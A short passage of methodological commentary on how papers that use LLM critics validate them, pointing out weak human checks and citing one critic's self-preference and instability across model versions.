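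Other papers report human checks that are weaker than they sound. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four people rated how appropriate the critic's judgments were on 250 responses. Seeing a verdict first can sway a person towards it, so these ratings are weaker evidence than independent labels. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had people score 198 answers, but all the answers came from GPT-4o mini and four of the five annotators were authors. The human scores correlated with the critic's at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, but these figures don't show how well the critic judged other models.

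Disclosing a critic's limitations can also help readers judge how far to trust a result. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a study of critics that rate peer reviews, reports that its critic favours its own output and that its ratings depend heavily on the model version, with a kappa of only 0.14. Readers therefore know not to carry its scores over to another version.
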